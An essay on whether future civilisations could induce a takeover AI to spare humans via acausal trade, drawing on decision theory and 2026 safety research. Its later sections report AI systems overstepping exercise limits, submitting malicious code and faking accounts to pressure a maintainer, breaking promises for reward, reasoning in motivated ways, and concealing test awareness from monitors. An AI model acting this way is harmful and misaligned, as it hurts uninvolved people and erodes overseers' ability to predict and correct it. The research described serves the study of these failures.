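Both methods also reward unconditional cooperators, such as an AI that would have spared its creators anyway. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. Agents who used it would reward only AIs that demand a reward, which gives AIs a reason to be less kind.

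Simulation becomes harder with more than two players. If each program has a 1% chance of cooperating outright and otherwise simulates two others, each simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average. After ten rounds there are more than 900, and the number keeps growing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by having each program first draw a random number that limits how deep its simulations go. Their most general result requires all players to read the same random numbers, which agents in separate worlds can't do. But they also show that private random numbers are enough to support cooperation when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the others. An AI's payoff has this form if it simply adds up the planets it gets from different rewarders.

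### Without the source code

All of these programs read their partner's source code. Critch calls this an extreme assumption for two people but a trivial one for computer systems. That is true when the systems can exchange files, but an AI and its rewarders can't. The rewarders may be able to reconstruct something like the AI's code by simulating how people build such systems. The AI's task is much harder, because it would have to reconstruct the code of a far more advanced civilisation, and it probably couldn't run that code anyway.

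Even with another agent's code, the AI might learn little about that agent. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, which is partly why they prefer simulation. In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld likewise wondered what programs anyone can prove things about. Filan treats the proofs as a stand-in for good beliefs about the other agent. He hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs too, but doesn't know whether it does. Any proof would also have to be about the program the agent actually runs.

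A rough model may still be enough for the AI. Oesterheld suggests that a program could skip the long chain of simulations if it recognised that each step copies the one before. Similarly, a young AI could reason about a short description of the rewarders, such as "people who reward mercy if they detect it". Suppose it gives this description a 5% chance of being right, and expects a discrimination of 0.8 if it is right and no reward otherwise. Its estimate of the overall discrimination is then 0.04. At equal measures, that is four times what Greenblatt's figures require, but less than half of what Matolcsi's offer of ten planets requires.

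### Choosing among many possible rewarders

The AI also has to consider that other agents might reward it for different behavior. Matolcsi lists this among the ways his plan could fail. If there are many reasons to simulate the Earth, the AI may become so unsure of what its simulators want that it ignores them all, or it may serve the simulators it considers most likely.

Different demands don't necessarily conflict. If one group rewards the AI for leaving people alive and another rewards it for preserving the whales, it can earn both rewards. Greenblatt argues that for an AI with roughly linear goals and evidential or updateless reasoning, the number of possible simulators hardly matters. Such an AI can multiply the size of each reward by the rewarder's discrimination and measure, then add the results for rewarders who want people alive and subtract those for rewarders who want them dead.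 It should spare people if the total exceeds the measure-weighted value of what it gives up by doing so.

A reader asked why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't also run simulations and reward young AIs for adopting its goal. Matolcsi answered that few others have anything on Earth to protect, and the arithmetic supports him. If two AIs each value all planets equally, an uneven trade of planets leaves one of them worse off and an even trade benefits neither. They can gain from trading only if they can make something that serves both goals.

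Other evolved creatures could be stronger rivals. One commenter imagined that in the Triassic period, relatives of crocodiles might have had a 20% chance of producing a superintelligence that shared their values, while humane superintelligences might hold only 0.01% of the resulting worlds. Superintelligences with the crocodile relatives' values would then hold a share 2,000 times as large, and an AI that realised this would commit itself to finding out what the dominant coalition wants. The commenter thought that going from no acausal trade to trading with humane rewarders was a larger step than going from there to trading with crows or whales.

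Matolcsi thinks that humane rewarders stand out because they remember being afraid. Some of the people who would control a successful future were alive in 2024 and hoped that something would make an AI spare their families. No crow had such a hope during a prehistoric war with the primates, and he doubts that a crow civilisation would care much about its less intelligent cousins. This makes it plausible that humans would reward an AI for sparing people, but it doesn't show that they would offer the largest reward. A more powerful group matters only if it wants something that the AI can't do while people are alive.

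Soares saw further competition for the rewarders' resources. A competent civilisation that wants insurance could start with its own near misses, such as an AI that a small group of rogues might have launched too early. The civilisation would have a good idea of what that AI wanted, so it could make an attractive offer, and it might have nothing left for distant strangers. Soares also expected the AI to prefer the best offer for its creators' minds, which might come from aliens. Greenblatt replied that some aliens might give up a huge share of their resources to perform rituals on a conquered civilisation, although he was sceptical. If they only want scans, anyone can copy those, so there is no shortage.

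An AI that counts its simulated copies is easier to influence, which also makes it less reliable. Another commenter warned that agents who accept this kind of argument will be exploited by the first person who learns how. Greenblatt answered that Matolcsi's offer doesn't exploit the AI, because the AI expects to end up with more than it gives. But he agreed that an AI swayed by the number of copies would attract every simulator who wanted something from it, and would probably lose all its resources. Matolcsi thinks humanity may be the first simulator such an AI thinks of, and so may get a concession from it before the others do.

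### Reasons not to look

Knowing more about the rewarders can help the AI, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that knowledge can also weaken an agent. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other must then swerve or crash. An agent that chooses purely by consequences gives in to any commitment it knows about, so each such agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have done. This race to commit depends on the order in which each agent learns and commits in its own reasoning, so it can happen even between worlds with no common clock.

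The AI and its rewarders could race to set the size of the reward. Suppose the AI gives up one planet by sparing its creators, and the rewarders value the creators at 31 planets, so that any reward in between leaves both sides better off. Rewarders who fix their offer at two planets before considering the AI's demands may get the creators spared for two. An AI that fixes its demand at 30 before considering the rewarders may get 30. If both do this, they make no deal and the creators die. Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AIs each resolve to punish bullies but define a fair bargain slightly differently, and end up at war.

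Neither side has to give in or refuse completely. In this example, an offer of 16 gives each side a gain of 15. If the AI foresees an offer of only six, which would give the rewarders a gain of 25, it can accept with a probability just under 60%. The rewarders then gain slightly less than 15 on average, so they don't benefit from offering less, and most of the creators still survive. But the rewarders must foresee this response, and both sides must roughly agree on what offer is fair.

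*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could resist such pressure by simulating nobody until it had made its own commitment. The writer later found a possibly fatal flaw in this argument and fell back on the weaker claim that a suitable rule can stop a slight overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. Kokotajlo is sceptical that agents would wait until they are wise enough to commit well, because waiting puts an agent at a disadvantage in the race. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that.

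An agent could go further and appear unable to reason about others at all. A driver swerves to avoid a boulder without wondering what the boulder would do if he didn't, so a driver who can pass for a boulder wins at Chicken. For the same reason, nobody gains by threatening an AI that can't understand threats. But distant agents also have no reason to offer a reward to an AI that seems unable to think about them, so it would avoid their threats but lose the planets they might have given it. The rewarders, by contrast, benefit from looking like a fixed rule that rewards mercy and never bargains, because a young AI can then predict them easily and has no reason to hold out for more.

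An AI looking for agents that would reward it would run into trouble if it treated every mind it can imagine as a possible bargaining partner, because most of them have no interest in it. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Someone who finds the rock has no reason to be generous to it, unless another agent put it there to see how people treat rocks. Filan said that most things in the world, such as a water bottle, aren't agents, and that treating them all as possible bargaining partners would lead to trouble.

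Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* proposes preventing the problem by building the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. Yudkowsky gives several reasons besides the danger that the AI will come to believe it lives in someone's simulation. A hostile mind that the AI models in detail might escape from the model and take control. A simulated paperclip maximiser might blackmail the AI into changing its goals and hiding this from its programmers. And if the AI imagined an alien civilisation in enough detail, it might create conscious beings and harm them. He knows of no task for an AI of limited scope that requires thinking about aliens. But designers would have to suppress a natural line of inquiry, since any capable mind might wonder why the sky shows no sign of other civilisations.

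A commenter found the worry about hostile simulated minds unconvincing, arguing that an AI with that much computing power would surely also be thinking about how to think. Designers would then need to make sure it could judge its own weaknesses, which the commenter said they have to do anyway. The reply on the page was that the worry is about an AI whose goals keep it from using most of its intelligence, and that a smaller mind inside it without that restraint could be more dangerous than the AI itself.

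If an AI with this restriction seized power anyway, perhaps because its designers made some other mistake, it might later remove the restriction and start thinking about other worlds. But by then it would have made its most important decisions about the Earth.

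## What present AI systems show about predicting AI decisions

No AI has taken over a planet, so nobody can check whether one would spare its creators for a distant reward. But researchers can test some of the habits this exchange depends on. They have changed what models believe about who rewards them and have replayed a decision that went badly.

### Rewarders that a model only believes in

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The study, by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, measures how far a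 model's behavior follows its beliefs about the grader.

The simplest test is to mention the grader in the prompt. One model, asked for a random odd number, saw a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4. But models can be suspicious of such hints, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented research papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy of the model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy writes list comprehensions minus how often the second does. The researchers compared two copies because a single copy might write more list comprehensions just because the documents had brought them to mind, or because it had concluded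 that the user wanted them too.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run for capability, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gap stayed small. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early version's behavior depended on this much less.

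To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their graders. The gap was 86 percentage points for the one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The gap resembles a − b, the difference that the distant rewarders' policy makes to an AI's conduct, but it compares two opposite beliefs, whereas a − b compares a reward with no reward. If each belief accounts for half the gap, and the model would write list comprehensions half the time with neither belief, then a is 0.93 and b is 0.5 for the model trained to exploit graders. If an AI responded this strongly to distant rewarders, they would gain by giving it ten planets as long as they valued a rescued Earth at more than about 22 planets. With the unmodified model's gap, the threshold would be about 40 planets. An AI would give up far more by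 sparing the Earth than by changing its coding style, so its real response could be much weaker.

A more serious difference is that graders shaped these models, but no distant civilisation has ever rewarded one. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026) examines whether such a model would also respond to incentives from further away. A future civilisation could promise to score a model's present actions long afterwards, or to run copies of it under different rules. A model that has learned to please its immediate grader might ignore all such promises, or it might respond to all of them, including those from people who want the opposite of what the rewarders want.

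The rewarders would also need to know why the AI seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it to protect some other goal. A model with another goal might accept planets as a reward, but one that wants approval for its own sake might have no use for them and prefer a better chance of staying switched on.

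### Questions about predictors

An AI that responds to rewarders it believes in may still reason causally and refuse to act for any reward that its action doesn't cause. In 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which tests how language models reason about predictors and about agents similar to themselves. It uses questions with an answer that all decision theorists accept to measure skill, and questions that theorists disagree on to measure attitude.

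Attitudes varied considerably between the models of 2024, but more skilled ones tended to favour evidential reasoning. Among philosophers, specialists in decision theory tend to favour causal reasoning. If the tendency in models held for much more capable AIs, it would help the rewarders, who have little influence over a causal reasoner that is sure its world is real. But the 2024 models were far weaker than those of 2026, and a model might favour evidential reasoning because of what people have written about these puzzles. The dataset also records only models' stated choices.

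### What a model says and what it does

An incident in July 2026, in which nobody was harmed, showed how far a model's answers can differ from its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

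During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether this belief explained the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

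Once about four pieces of evidence had been added, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it continued the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces added. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most of the attacks, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Someone forecasting its behavior from its answers would have expected fewer attacks as evidence was added. But its behavior didn't change through the 16th addition, so over that range the changes in its answers wouldn't have helped predict whether it would attack.

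Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Still, rewarders who asked a copy of an AI whether it would spare its creators could easily get a sincere answer that was wrong.

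A capable AI can fail to notice its own mistakes, which makes its decisions harder to predict. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that Mythos 5 made about whether a project's maintainer was real. All of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that let the model carry on with its task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to finish the task.

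An AI that wanted the Earth might similarly persuade itself that no one would reward it for mercy. Rewarders who assumed it would choose whatever best served its goals would then predict the wrong choice. But if they knew the direction of this bias, they could correct for it, and a consistent bias is easier to predict than random error.

### Replays and forecasts from similar models

Replaying the decision was a better guide than asking about it. When the researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before the attack, it attacked again every time. In the original test, it exceeded its limits in only about a fifth of the 43 runs. If the runs are independent samples, they narrow the underlying rate only to between roughly 11% and 35%.

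This matters more for rewarders who want to forecast what a particular AI did in another world than for Matolcsi's trials, in which each copy earns a reward by its own conduct. Such rewarders would do best to start their copy from as late a point in the AI's history as possible, when most of what shapes the decision has already happened. But according to Soares, survivors who have the exact code of the AI that destroyed a failed world have very little measure. Survivors who split off earlier would have to start from an earlier point, or from a similar AI of their own.

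One AI's behavior may be a poor guide to what a similar AI will do. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
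| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code about one two-hundredth as often as Mythos 5, the previous version from the same company. Survivors who predicted this behavior in one model from the other would have been badly wrong.

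Two AIs with equal rates can also have different policies. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that doing so would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier. An AI that is about to take over a world has overcome most of its obstacles, so rewarders can't infer from its good behavior when it was weaker that it will be merciful, unless they know why it behaved well.

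### Copies that suspect a test

The models reacted differently depending on what they suspected. When Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was simulated, it treated this as permission to attack. Newer Anthropic models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, and this generally led them not to attack. Matolcsi's plan relies on the second reaction. A young AI that only doubts its world is real may become less careful with the people in it, so for the plan to work, the AI must also believe that the simulators will judge how it treats those people.

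Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated exercises, although it identified them as alignment tests 45% of the time when asked afterwards. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in a later AISI test. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement in newer Anthropic models comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

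Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's figures from audits in which an investigator examined a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5, that activity linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. Rewarders would need that estimate to correct for the effect when they observe a model in a trial.

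They would also need to know how often the AI suspects a test in the real world. In Matolcsi's offer, with equal measures and one simulated copy for each real AI, an AI that always spares people gains ten planets and gives up the real Earth, for a net gain of nine. Suppose another AI spares people only when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of simulations. It gains 9.6 planets on average and gives up the real Earth only as often as it suspects a test there. It does better than the AI that always spares people if that happens less than 60% of the time, and worse if it happens more often.

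Järviniemi and colleagues report that some present models suspect they are in a simulation during ordinary use, so false alarms are common enough to matter. A superintelligence would probably raise fewer, but a young AI that had just taken power would have little experience of real takeovers to compare with simulated ones.

### Reading a model's internal states

Rewarders could avoid relying on what a model says if they could read its policy from its internals. Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years towards a full account of the mechanisms inside models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that such an account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic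 Vision for Interpretability*.

Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has proved easier. At each step, the model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe this list in words and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Both copies score higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so.

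A tool like this would help rewarders who run copies identify an AI that behaves well only while it suspects a trial. They would still have to run the AI, since there is no activity to translate until the model is working on something. They might be able to run it on a short question about the exchange instead of a whole simulated takeover, but the replays of Mythos 5 suggest that a model may think quite differently when answering a question than in the middle of a task.

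Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but that they aren't reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A much less reliable tool could be enough for distant rewarders, because they can tolerate frequent mistakes.

An AI's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to read, but it is becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Rewarders with superintelligences could presumably learn far more from a model's internal activity than people can today, but they would need the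 model or a good reconstruction of it. Survivors who had kept only a dangerous AI's writing might learn little from it about how the AI would treat its creators.
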